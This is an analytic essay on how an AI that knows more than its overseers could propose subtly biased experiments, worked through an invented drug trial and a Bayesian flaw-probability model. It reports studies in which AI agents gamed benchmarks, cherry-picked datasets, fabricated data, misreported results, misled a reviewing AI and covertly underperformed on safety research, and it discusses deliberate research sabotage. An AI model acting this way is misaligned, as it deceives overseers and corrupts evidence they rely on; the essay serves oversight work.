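# Subtly flawed experiment designs proposed by a more capable AI

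## When a more capable AI designs the test of its own claim

A subtly flawed experiment design is a plan that looks like a fair test of a hypothesis but would probably support the hypothesis even if it were false. People write such plans too, knowingly or not, but the problem takes a new form now that AI systems generate hypotheses and propose experiments to test them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes such systems and reports that laboratories have confirmed some of their findings. A system that knows more than its overseers may disagree with expert consensus, and the only practical way to settle the matter may be an experiment that the same system designed.

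Suppose an AI that has long outperformed medical specialists at their own work concludes that a cheap, familiar drug, X, prevents a common complication after surgery. The guidelines advise against X for these patients. The specialists read the AI's argument and can't find a mistake in it, but they can't rule one out. They give the claim a 5% chance of being true and ask for an experiment. The AI proposes a trial in 2,100 patients, half on X and half on a placebo. Here the AI is the proposer, and the overseers are the people who must approve the trial and act on its result, and who know less than the proposer.

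Asking for an experiment is sensible because someone who cannot follow the argument can still count complications. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, give the classic case for this kind of trust. Mendeleev used his periodic table to predict the density and atomic weight of gallium years before anyone had isolated the metal. Measurement then settled whether the table was right, and chemists did not have to accept Mendeleev's reasoning to weigh a sample.

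But Mendeleev did not design the weighing. Experiments are appealing because we assume they would come out differently if the claim were false. That assumption was safe for gallium because the chemists' methods did not depend on the periodic table. In the drug X trial, the proposer chooses the patients, the comparison, the event to count and how to count it. If those choices would produce fewer recorded complications whether or not X works, the overseers learn almost nothing from the result, however easy it is to read.

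### The parts of the trial

A hypothesis is a claim that an experiment could count against. Here, the hypothesis is that X lowers the share of patients who develop the complication from 10% to 7%. The control group is the patients who do not receive the treatment, here the 1,050 on placebo, and its complication rate is used to estimate what would have happened without X. A confound is a difference between the compared groups, other than the factor under test, that can produce the result. If the patients on X also had more experienced surgeons, the surgeons might explain the better outcome. Randomisation means assigning each patient to X or placebo by chance, which tends to spread such differences evenly over both groups, including differences nobody has thought of. The outcome measure is the event or quantity that the trial compares, such as a diagnosis of the complication within 30 days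 of the operation.

The drug X trial can still give the wrong result by chance. The false-positive rate, set at 5% in this trial, is the probability that the result favours X if X does nothing. Statistical power is the probability that the result favours X if X works as claimed. With 2,100 patients and a true fall from 10% to 7%, power is about 80%.

Both figures account only for chance. They leave out bias, which USC Mann's *Common Statistical Terms Used in Clinical Trials* (2022), adapting an international guideline, defines as a systematic tendency of a trial's design, conduct, analysis or evaluation to push the estimated effect away from its true value. *Can Systematic Reviews Inform GMO Risk Assessment and Risk Management?* points out that a larger trial reduces random error but not bias.

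Suppose X lowers fever, and the trial's protocol has doctors test for the complication only when a patient has a fever. Some complications in the X group will then go unrecorded. If that lowers the recorded rate from 10% to 7% while the true rate stays at 10%, the trial will favour a drug that doesn't prevent the complication about 80 times in 100, as often as a sound trial would favour a drug that worked. With 10,000 patients, it would do so nearly every time. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because the two groups were alike at the start. Blinding, which hides who is taking what from patients and doctors, doesn't prevent it either, because the doctors apply the same rule to everybody. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* makes the general point that investigators can randomise properly and still bias a trial through the comparator and outcomes they chose before the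 first patient enrolled.

### What counts as a subtle design flaw

A design flaw is a feature of the planned experiment that makes a result favouring the hypothesis likely even if the hypothesis is false. It is subtle if a competent reader can read the plan without noticing anything wrong. The fever rule would qualify, because it takes up one sentence of the protocol and looks like ordinary ward practice.

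In a trial run for *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals, researchers introduced crude flaws into 100 sound proposals by replacing the datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field. The approval rate of one model, GPT-5.4, fell from 77% to 1%. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) planted subtler flaws in 1,858 experiment plans drawn from published machine-learning papers. The median plan was about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2% of the text, or about twenty words. About a fifth of the edits introduced a confound. Others swapped in a measure that did not match the claim, or gave one side of the comparison more tuning or more information.

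One of their categories of flaw, the "blocked mechanism", would not make a false claim look true. It covers plans that remove the situation in which the method under test could help. For example, a trial of X in patients who rarely develop the complication would waste money and might lead people to abandon a good drug, but it would not convince anyone that an ineffective drug works.

An overseer cannot count on defences against research fraud to catch a biased design. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2020) defines fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification as manipulating materials, processes or data so that the research record is inaccurate. In the fever example the record is accurate, and an auditor who compared the trial's database with the hospital's files would find a perfect match. The rule also exempts honest error and differences of opinion,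 an exemption that the US Office of Research Integrity (2025) repeats in its guidance.

People can also carry out a sound plan badly, as when a pharmacy mixes up the tablets or nurses skip follow-up visits for one group. EUPATI's *Bias*, a glossary entry written for patients, calls faults in how people carry out a trial operational bias and faults in its design or analysis statistical bias. AI research agents show both. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, treats drift during implementation as one failure and the models' failure to detect basic faults of design and statistics as another. Close monitoring of the wards would catch the mixed-up tablets but not a flaw in the fever rule, because staff can follow a flawed rule exactly.

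Honest disagreement about method is harder to tell apart from a flaw, but people who disagree can point to the feature in dispute, whereas a subtle flaw is one that nobody has noticed. For example, RECOVERY, a large British trial of Covid-19 treatments, tested the steroid dexamethasone without a placebo, so doctors and patients knew who was getting it. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* lists this among the trial's limitations. A defender could reply that the trial counted deaths, and a doctor's beliefs about a drug have little influence on whether a patient is recorded as dead. *The importance of using placebo controls in nonpharmacological randomised trials* accepts that those who assess outcomes may not need blinding when the outcome is as objective as mortality. A critic could answer that knowing the treatment may have changed the rest of the patient's care.

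### What the capability gap adds

Human researchers have produced designs that favor one result without any help from AI. The first advantage of a proposer that knows more than its overseers is that it can better predict results. In the benchmark of Tu and colleagues, an AI agent receives a laboratory procedure and a list of conditions, and must rank the conditions by the result each will give. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. The best of thirteen set-ups scored 0.478, and twelve of the thirteen beat chance on unpublished experiments. These predictions are far from reliable, but a designer that can predict somewhat better than chance which conditions will give the higher reading can already bias the choice of conditions.

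*The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes machine-learning tools that use past patient data to refine a trial's admission criteria and outcome measures, and to predict the control group's results before the trial begins. A newspaper report, Aletihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يسرّع تصميم التجارب السريرية*, describes one such system, EmulatRx, in which five AI agents rehearse a trial on hospital records. The system reproduced several known treatment effects and flagged groups of patients whom a treatment helped and others whom it put at risk. Such a rehearsal helps patients, but it also shows which admission rule and which outcome would make drug X look best, and the overseers may see only the final plan.

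Overseers' forecasts are an unevenly reliable check. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts correctly predicted the outcomes of experiments only about 20% of the time. But they could tell which outcomes they were able to predict. They were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable and about 5% of the time on those they thought only an experiment could answer. So an expert's confidence that a design would show no effect if X were useless should be taken seriously, but merely seeing no reason for the design to be biased is much weaker evidence.

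The proposer may also know more about the quirks of instruments, laboratories and patient populations. The fever rule is dangerous only to someone who fails to connect a fact about pharmacology with a fact about how wards order tests. One specialist among the overseers may know the first fact and another the second, but the proposer may know both, along with many others like them.

The AI can also give a reason for every choice. If asked about the fever rule, it could say that testing everybody would cause false alarms and needless treatment, which may well be true. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the errors in AI-made research will be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the AI has no hidden aim. The paper is about AI safety research, and it acknowledges that in most fields later work exposes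 such errors. Later work would probably expose the error about X too, but by then hospitals might have given a useless drug to a great many people.

### The case for letting the AI propose tests

None of this is a reason to side with the consensus by default. In March 2020, WHO's *Clinical management of severe acute respiratory infection (SARI)* advised doctors not to give corticosteroids, a family of drugs that includes dexamethasone, routinely for viral pneumonia outside clinical trials. The advice rested largely on observational studies of other viruses, and some of those studies were confounded by indication. Doctors tend to give steroids to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die, which makes the drug look harmful. An American hospital panel made a similar recommendation, according to *The Penn Medicine COVID-19 Therapeutics Committee*. But *Effect of Different Corticosteroid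 Regimens* notes that one major guideline weakly favoured steroids for patients on ventilators while another weakly opposed them.

RECOVERY then compared 2,104 patients on dexamethasone with 4,321 on usual care. University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) reported that deaths among ventilated patients fell by about a third, or one death prevented for roughly every eight patients treated. The Penn panel reversed its position. Patients who needed no help with breathing did not benefit, so the sceptics had been partly right. But if overseers had refused to test a cheap drug because the guidelines were against it, many people would have died without it. People designed that trial, so it is not evidence about AI designers, but it does show that a claim against the guidelines can deserve a test.

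There is also evidence that AI can be the better designer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts the same machine-learning problems and had a separate AI write all the code, so they competed on which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. To reach the same score, the best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about 30 times as much. The tasks had quick feedback and a scoring program that the contestants did not write. The result supports the view that a capable AI will find efficient experiments, but it does not show whether the AI will find fair ones when it also chooses how to measure success.

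An AI's unconventional choices can also work well. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that was asked to design molecules against new Covid-19 variants and chose smaller antibodies called nanobodies over the usual ones. Two of the team's 92 candidates bound well to both the newer variants and the original virus. The result is convincing in large part because a separate group of human scientists did the laboratory testing.

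Overseers can estimate the harm of refusal. Suppose 100,000 patients a year have the operation in the invented example. If X works as claimed, leaving it unused means 3,000 avoidable complications a year. Even if the chance that it works is only 5%, as the experts estimate, the expected loss is 150 avoidable complications a year until someone runs a trial. Overseers can weigh that loss against the cost of the trial and the harm of believing a wrong result. Zitnik contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A hospital system may get one good chance to test X in a decade, so it matters a great deal whether the overseers can trust the design.

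### An order for checking a proposal

Before anyone circulates the plan, the overseers should choose a few competent designers who will not see it, because people who have studied the proposer's design can no longer produce an independent one.

The others can then start with the claim, before reading the protocol. They write down what X is supposed to do, how large the effect should be, and what result would make them abandon the idea. They ask how the trial would probably come out if X did nothing, and how far a positive result could move them from 5%. If even a flawless trial of this size could not change their decision, they should send the plan back before spending weeks on its details.

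The overseers next examine who receives X, who does not, and what else differs between the two groups. Then they trace a single complication from the patient's body to the trial's database and ask at each step whether X could interfere with the recording. They might catch the fever rule here. It makes sense to fix the analysis only after the outcome measure is settled, and to do so in writing and in public before the first patient enrols.

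Outside reviewers should see the plan at this stage, while it is still easy to change. If the reviewers find no flaws, the overseers should ask how often such reviewers catch deliberately planted ones. The overseers now give the hypothesis, without the proposer's plan, to the designers they kept apart, who design their own test. A positive result from the proposer's trial alone may justify paying for this second test, but rewriting the guidelines should wait for the second test's result.

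## Why an AI's design may favour its own hypothesis

Those checks take weeks, and how useful they are depends on how likely the proposer is to have written a biased plan. The flaw probability, f, is the chance that a hidden flaw makes the experiment support the hypothesis, given that the hypothesis is false. In the invented trial, f is the chance that something like the fever rule would make X look effective if X did nothing. Overseers can't measure f for a single plan, so they have to estimate it from how such flaws arise and how often AI systems have produced them.

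### Sabotage, approval and habit

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could put the fever rule into the protocol on purpose. This would be research sabotage, the deliberate corruption of research by the system that carries it out or plans it. The AI would need a flaw that produces the result it wants and that its particular overseers will miss. If sabotage is the cause, flaws should therefore appear in disputes where the AI has something at stake, and in the part of the plan the overseers understand least. For a hospital team with three statisticians and no pharmacologist, that part would be the pharmacology.

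An AI with no such goal could write the same rule because of its training. Developers train models partly on ratings of the models' work by people, or by other models that imitate people's ratings. A fault lowers a plan's rating only if the rater notices it, so training removes the obvious faults and leaves the others. If this is the cause, flaws should appear in plans on every subject, including those where the AI has nothing to gain. The sample size and the randomisation would usually be sound, because reviewers always check them, and the flaws would be in less obvious places, like the fever rule.

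The AI may simply be copying common practice. Models learn to write protocols from published ones, so if surgical trials usually test only feverish patients, the proposer may do the same without considering what that means for X. A specialist who has read criticism of earlier trials should recognise these flaws. An AI may also lean toward the result the user hopes for, just as the wording of a prompt can steer its analysis of data. In that case, the flaws should favour a different result if the user hopes for a different one. With drug X, they might even work against the AI's own claim, since the experts who asked for the trial expect X to fail.

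Once overseers have found a flaw, they can partly tell these explanations apart by asking for a trial of a similar drug on which the AI has no opinion, or by repeating the request but saying they hope for the opposite result. If the fever rule appears in every design, habit or training is enough to explain it. The trial of X would be biased whatever the cause, so knowing the cause matters more for deciding how far to trust the AI in future than for deciding what to do with this plan.

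### What AI systems have done when they ran the research

Two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested both on an invented task, in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. The systems could not have seen the task in training, and the researchers knew what an honest result would look like.

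In one experiment, the systems chose four of twenty datasets on which to test their method. The datasets ranged from easy to extremely hard, but their names did not indicate their difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 saw only the names, 18.0% of its choices came from the easiest of five tiers, about what chance would give. When it also saw the best earlier score on each dataset, which revealed the easy ones, the share rose to 47.1%, although nobody had told it to make its method look good. Competing methods also score higher on easy datasets, so this choice would raise the reported score without necessarily making the new method win.

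Luo and colleagues also flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that even a perfect method could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system looked at the test answers in advance. Yet The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its twenty runs. It had used only part of the data or made up new data, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did something similar and recorded faster training as the reason in its logs. That suggests convenience rather than a plan to deceive, but the papers would still have misled readers.

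The largest effect came from the way the systems choose among their own attempts. The researchers ranked sets of five attempts by their results on the training data, then swapped the test scores so that the lowest-ranked attempt had the best one. The swap raised the rate at which The AI Scientist v2 chose that attempt from 0% to 49%, and the rate for Agent Laboratory from 1% to 10%. When a system picks the attempt with the best test score, part of that score is luck, and a reader who sees only the chosen attempt can't tell how much. The same would happen if a proposer rehearsed many versions of a trial and submitted the most successful one.

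Luo and colleagues gave both systems two equally valid measures, one of which they had made less flattering, and neither system systematically picked the better-looking one. However, in 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported other measures instead of the two it was given.

More capable systems have since done much better research, and have also tried to cheat. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model on the answers of a weaker one. Scores ran from 0, if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. After five more days, the AI agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

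Some of the agents' entries scored well by defeating the purpose of the test. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a coding task, where the model was supposed to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program and read off the answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. The best legitimate method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on new coding tasks, and it produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Anthropic attributes this to the agents' tendency to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. A proposer could do the same with drug X, without any dishonesty, by choosing hospitals whose patients happen to respond unusually well.

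The disappointing result on Claude Sonnet 4 came from a trial of one method, and later work has been more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery. In their last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

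Chen and colleagues also counted how often the agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), and none of these was among the methods that the researchers reported. In 26 cases, an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, it had tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals, for instance by passing off a banned plan as harmless. Those eight, half a percent of all the methods, are the closest that any of these studies comes to a deliberately misleading design. But the agents worked under close monitoring, and the researchers point out that the agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

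AI errors don't always favour the AI's own ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two experiments in which agents had six days to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents proposed some directions that impressed experts, then quickly gave them up because of poor or synthetic data. The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that one of these authors, David Africa, thought the results came from choices the agent had made after the fact, and complained that heavy hedging hid what the agent had done. The research group Epoch AI reported the opposite fault in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), where two models fell far short of a recent human-designed training method and overstated their achievements in their write-ups. Overseers can't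 learn much about a design from how cautious or confident the write-up sounds.

### Designs on paper

The AI proposing the drug X trial only writes the plan, so tests of written plans are closer to its case. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the background and method of 300 published machine-learning papers and asked them to design the experiments. Another model scored each plan out of 30 against the published one, and the average was 14.81. The models were better at deciding which experiments to run than at choosing datasets, competing methods and measures. On those three, no model averaged more than 3 out of 5. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best overall, scored 4.62 for supplementary analyses and 2.01 for datasets.

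These scores probably understate what current models can do, because the models tested are no longer the newest and the grader may have marked down a good plan for differing from the published one. A low score also doesn't mean that a plan favours its hypothesis. But the plan for the drug trial could have the same weaknesses in what it compares and how it measures the result, even if its overall structure is impressive.

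An AI can name the result that would refute its hypothesis and still propose a design that favours it. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four models each read 200 small groups of related papers and required them to propose, for each group, a hypothesis, a minimal test and the outcome that would count against the hypothesis. Models can do this routinely. In 147 of 180 judgements, the AI judge saw no difference in falsifiability between the two proposals. But Wang and colleagues also found that having to name a refuting outcome made proposals easier to audit without making them better. The biased trial of X would also meet this requirement. Its protocol could truthfully state that equal complication rates would refute the hypothesis, even though the fever rule made equal rates unlikely.

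### How far the argument from training holds

Bowkis and colleagues give the most developed argument that ordinary training will leave hidden flaws in AI research. Their argument applies to tasks that have no clear criterion of success and that people systematically misjudge. Deciding whether recorded complications are a fair stand-in for real ones may be such a task, though counting complications is not. They add that a flawed measure does more damage once AI systems choose the measures, because all later work that relies on the measure inherits the flaw.

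Bowkis and colleagues' central reason is optimisation pressure, the tendency of training to make work look right to the people who judge it. Suppose a model's plans contain 100 flaws, reviewers notice 80, and training eliminates those 80. The plans are now much better, but reviewers find nothing even though 20 flaws remain, which is a good reason to distrust a clean review. To conclude that AI plans are worse than human ones, we would also have to assume that training creates new hidden flaws, perhaps because flaws that produce striking results earn better ratings, or that reviewers stop looking carefully. Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training puts more of this pressure on AI. They claim only that reviewed AI research *could* end up with more errors than human research.

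They do cite measurements showing that models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. A false hypothesis is a little like an impossible task, since a fair trial is unlikely to support it. But a coding agent can see that its program fails, while a proposer that sincerely believes its hypothesis has no failure to cover up when it writes the plan.

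Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that humans don't, which reviewers will not think to look for. Their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under study that it is being tested. Luo and colleagues measured a similar problem in Agent Laboratory. When it chose four datasets from a list, it took the first four 82.4% of the time, whatever the order. A reviewer of the finished paper would see four reasonable datasets and have no reason to suspect that they were chosen for their position on the list.

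There is also fairly good evidence that AI systems make similar errors because they share training data and methods. When Anthropic's nine agents started without different suggested directions, they soon settled on similar ideas. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods proposed to reduce flattery followed the same earlier paper. These results show that AI systems have similar ideas, which makes similar mistakes likely, but neither study measured whether the agents missed the same flaws. If the overseers ask three copies of the proposer to check the drug X protocol, they should not count the answers as three independent opinions.

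The last step in the argument is a prediction that some AI research will rest on reasoning people can't follow. Anthropic reports that its researchers could still interpret what the agents had done and why, but expects this may change. With an experiment, overseers don't have to follow the AI's theory of X, but they still have to understand why the trial is fair, and the AI's reasons for proposing an unusual outcome measure could be as hard to assess as the theory.

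### Evidence about intent

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) gives the clearest case of an AI quietly doing worse research than it could. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes the report at length, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes its methods.

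OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. The gap stayed at 4.7 points after the researchers excluded open refusals and runs in which Astra decided in its written reasoning to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they also excluded every run whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. One OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi suggested that the model was uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break their safeguards. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would have told the user so.

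The report also offers some evidence for optimisation pressure. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for its outputs. According to IT之家, one of the automated graders used at that stage rated covert underperformance above an open refusal and a full attempt in some tests. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the behaviour.

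An AI's good intentions would do little to ensure that its design for a trial of X was sound. An AI that was sure X works might be uneasy about leaving 1,050 patients on placebo, and might quietly add a rule that lets doctors switch the sickest of them to X. That rule would make X look less effective than it is. Astra's behaviour also held research back, so it is evidence that AI systems can hide shortcomings in their work, but not that those shortcomings favour the AI's own hypothesis.

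Researchers have also looked for outright sabotage. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) found no unprompted sabotage in the deployments it covered. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) cites that work to support the view that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, but adds that much less is known about an adversary that can intervene at any stage from the design to the presentation of results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains how the UK's AI Security Institute builds scenarios for this kind of test. Its researchers vary whether the work concerns safety and whether it would change or monitor the model doing it. The second variation matters because an AI that behaves well when it has nothing to lose may behave differently when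 it does. An AI defending its own claim about X is in a somewhat similar position, although the threat in these scenarios is to the model itself rather than to its claim about a drug.

### A starting value for f

None of these studies measured f, and none observed an AI more capable than its overseers designing a test of a claim on which it disagreed with experts. Luo and colleagues' flipped-label experiment gives the nearest figure, because the researchers knew the highest score an honest test could give. Across both systems, four of forty runs (10%) scored far above that maximum, but with so few runs the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

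The figure could be too high for the drug X trial. The two systems also carried out their own experiments, whereas hospital staff would run the trial and would not invent patients to save time. In addition, nobody had reviewed the systems' plans, and current models are more capable than the ones Luo and colleagues tested. But the figure could also be too low, because a more capable proposer may make fewer crude mistakes and more that nobody recognises. The 2.4% cheating rate from Chen and colleagues can't replace it, because that rate includes only the cheating that a monitor caught and leaves out honest errors.

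For a plan that nobody has checked, 10% is a reasonable starting value, as long as the overseers also work out what they would conclude at 3% and at 30%. The evidence doesn't justify starting at 1%, which would mean that if the proposer designed trials for a hundred false hypotheses, a hidden flaw would make only one of them look true. No study comes close to showing a rate that low. The evidence also doesn't justify 50% for a proposer with no sign of bad intent.

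If the overseers seriously suspect sabotage, past error rates are a poor guide to whether a given protocol is fair, because a saboteur could write ninety-nine fair protocols and corrupt only the one it cared about.

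## How much a positive result can prove

A flaw probability of 10% means a 10% chance that a hidden flaw will decide the result. Whether that is tolerable depends on how unlikely the claim was to begin with, and the overseers can work this out before anyone enrols.

They need the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable a result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the proposer's plan for 2,100 patients, a positive result has an 80% chance if X works as claimed and a 5% chance if X does nothing, so the Bayes factor is 16. That would raise the specialists' probability that X works from 5% to about 46%, even if the trial had no flaw. If the overseers find this too weak, they could ask for a stricter trial, with 90% power and a false-positive rate of 1%. That trial would need about 4,500 patients, and its Bayes factor would be 90 (0.9 divided by 0.01).

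Imagine 1,000 claims like the one about X, of which 50 are true. Fair trials of this kind would favour 45 of the 50 true claims and, by chance, 9 or 10 of the 950 false ones. So about 83% of the positive results would come from true claims. Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 90 gives odds of 90 to 19, or 83%.

### Adding the flaw probability

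Now suppose the design may contain a hidden flaw that makes the trial favour X whatever X does. With probability f the flaw is there, and a positive result is certain. With probability 1 − f the trial is fair, and the ordinary rates apply. The chance of a positive result is then f + 0.9(1 − f) if X works and f + 0.01(1 − f) if X does nothing, so:

Bayes factor = (f + 0.9(1 − f)) / (f + 0.01(1 − f))

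At f = 10%, the factor falls from 90 to about 8.3, and the claim's probability reaches only about 30%. Among the thousand imaginary claims, chance still produces about 9 false positives, but flaws add another 95, and there are only 45 or 46 true positives.

| Flaw probability (f) | Bayes factor of a positive result | Approximate probability that X works, starting from 5% | Highest probability that any positive result could give |
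|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 83% | no limit |
| 1% | 45 | 70% | 84% |
| 3% | 23 | 54% | 64% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 30% | 34% |
| 30% | 3.0 | 14% | 15% |

The last column follows from the formula. The top of the fraction is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and the bottom can't be smaller than f, so the Bayes factor can't exceed 1/f. At f = 10% the limit is 10, whatever the size of the trial. The overseers could enrol 100,000 patients and get a p-value of one in a billion, meaning that a fair trial of a useless drug would almost never produce such a favourable result. The probability of the claim still couldn't rise above 34%, because a tiny p-value rules out luck but leaves the flaw as likely an explanation as before.

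The value of f therefore affects whether money is better spent on a larger trial or on reducing f. Going from 2,100 patients to the stricter trial with 4,500 raises the final probability from 46% to 83% if f is zero, but only from 23% to 30% if f is 10%. Lowering f from 10% to 1% in the larger trial raises the final probability from 30% to 70%.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used the same formula with a bias term u in place of f, though u is a little broader because it also covers selective analysis and reporting. He estimated that a positive result from a well-run randomised trial is true about 85% of the time if the claim had a 50% chance of being true beforehand. The formula gives that figure for 80% power, a 5% false-positive rate and a bias of 10%. The proposer's original trial has the same figures if f is 10%, but a positive result raises the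 probability of the claim about X to only 23%, because that claim starts at 5%. Ioannidis (2022), *Correction*, restores parentheses missing from the 2005 paper's expression for false claims.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that Ioannidis's model lets no study provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) denied claiming that no study can be convincing. He replied that, even without chance errors, a finding can't be more than 50% credible unless the bias is smaller than the prior odds. For X, those odds are 1 to 19, so the bias, f, must be below about 5.3%. The critics have a point, since a bias that nobody could reduce would make strong evidence impossible. But overseers can reduce f by checking the design, and a second test by other designers would have its own flaws rather than the proposer's.

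### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the same f whether or not X works. Ioannidis also makes this assumption, arguing that researchers typically can't know which relationships are real. But a proposer that knows more than its overseers might be able to tell whether X works. A dishonest proposer needs a flaw only if X is useless, because a fair trial will probably favour X if it works.

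The value of f under a true claim hardly matters. A working drug already has a 90% chance of a positive result, and a flaw can raise that to 100% at most. Varying f for the true claim alone would keep the Bayes factor between 8.3 and 9.2. If X does nothing, however, a 10% flaw probability raises the chance of a positive result from 1% to 10.9%. The definition of f therefore assumes that the hypothesis is false, and overseers should estimate f on that assumption.

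A negative result is much easier to interpret. A flaw that guarantees a positive result can't produce a negative one, so f cancels out of the calculation. A negative result is about ten times as probable if X does nothing as if X works, so it lowers the probability that X works from 5% to about 0.5%. If the AI's trial comes back negative, overseers can mostly accept the result without deciding how far they trust the AI. They would still need to rule out flaws that make a negative result likely even if X works, such as testing X in patients who rarely develop the complication.

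### Rival explanations

The physicist E. T. Jaynes used a reported card-guessing experiment to explain why strong data can fail to convince (*Queer uses for probability theory*, in his textbook *Probability Theory*, 2003). A Mrs Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, when luck would give about 7,420, give or take 77. If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, the probability of telepathy would be a decimal beginning with more than a hundred nines.

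Jaynes still didn't believe in telepathy. Someone might have kept the records badly, hidden a small mirror, left out the days when Mrs Stewart did poorly, or invented the data. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", even the innocent ones. Each could have produced the reported score about as easily as telepathy could, and he considered each more probable from the start. The score was therefore strong evidence against luck, but it didn't favour telepathy over deception. In the trial of X, a lower recorded complication rate likewise can't favour "X works" over "the fever rule hid the complications", because either would lower the recorded rate.

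Jaynes recognised that this reasoning can make sensible people reject a truth. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore, and they did so until a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments for scientists to study. Jaynes had a similar experience with a new method of analysing signals. Other researchers would have believed a 50% improvement, but at first they didn't believe the real one, which was far larger. Jaynes and his colleagues won them over by giving away the programs, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves. An AI that is right about X might also do well to let doubters choose the test.

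*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same logic to expert calculations of catastrophic risk. If a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of disaster. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The 1% false-positive rate in the drug trial likewise holds only if the trial's design is sound.

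Ord and colleagues also collected error rates that can help estimate f. One study they cite estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Some of those flaws would work against the hypothesis, so the figure is not a direct estimate of f. But for a single trial to raise the probability of the claim about X from 5% to 95%, f would have to be below 0.28%, so the design would probably have to be more reliable than published science in general.

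More evidence of the same kind can even make a claim less likely. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses all pick the suspect. After the first few, each further identification lowers it, because in a fair line-up some witnesses should have failed to recognise even a guilty person.

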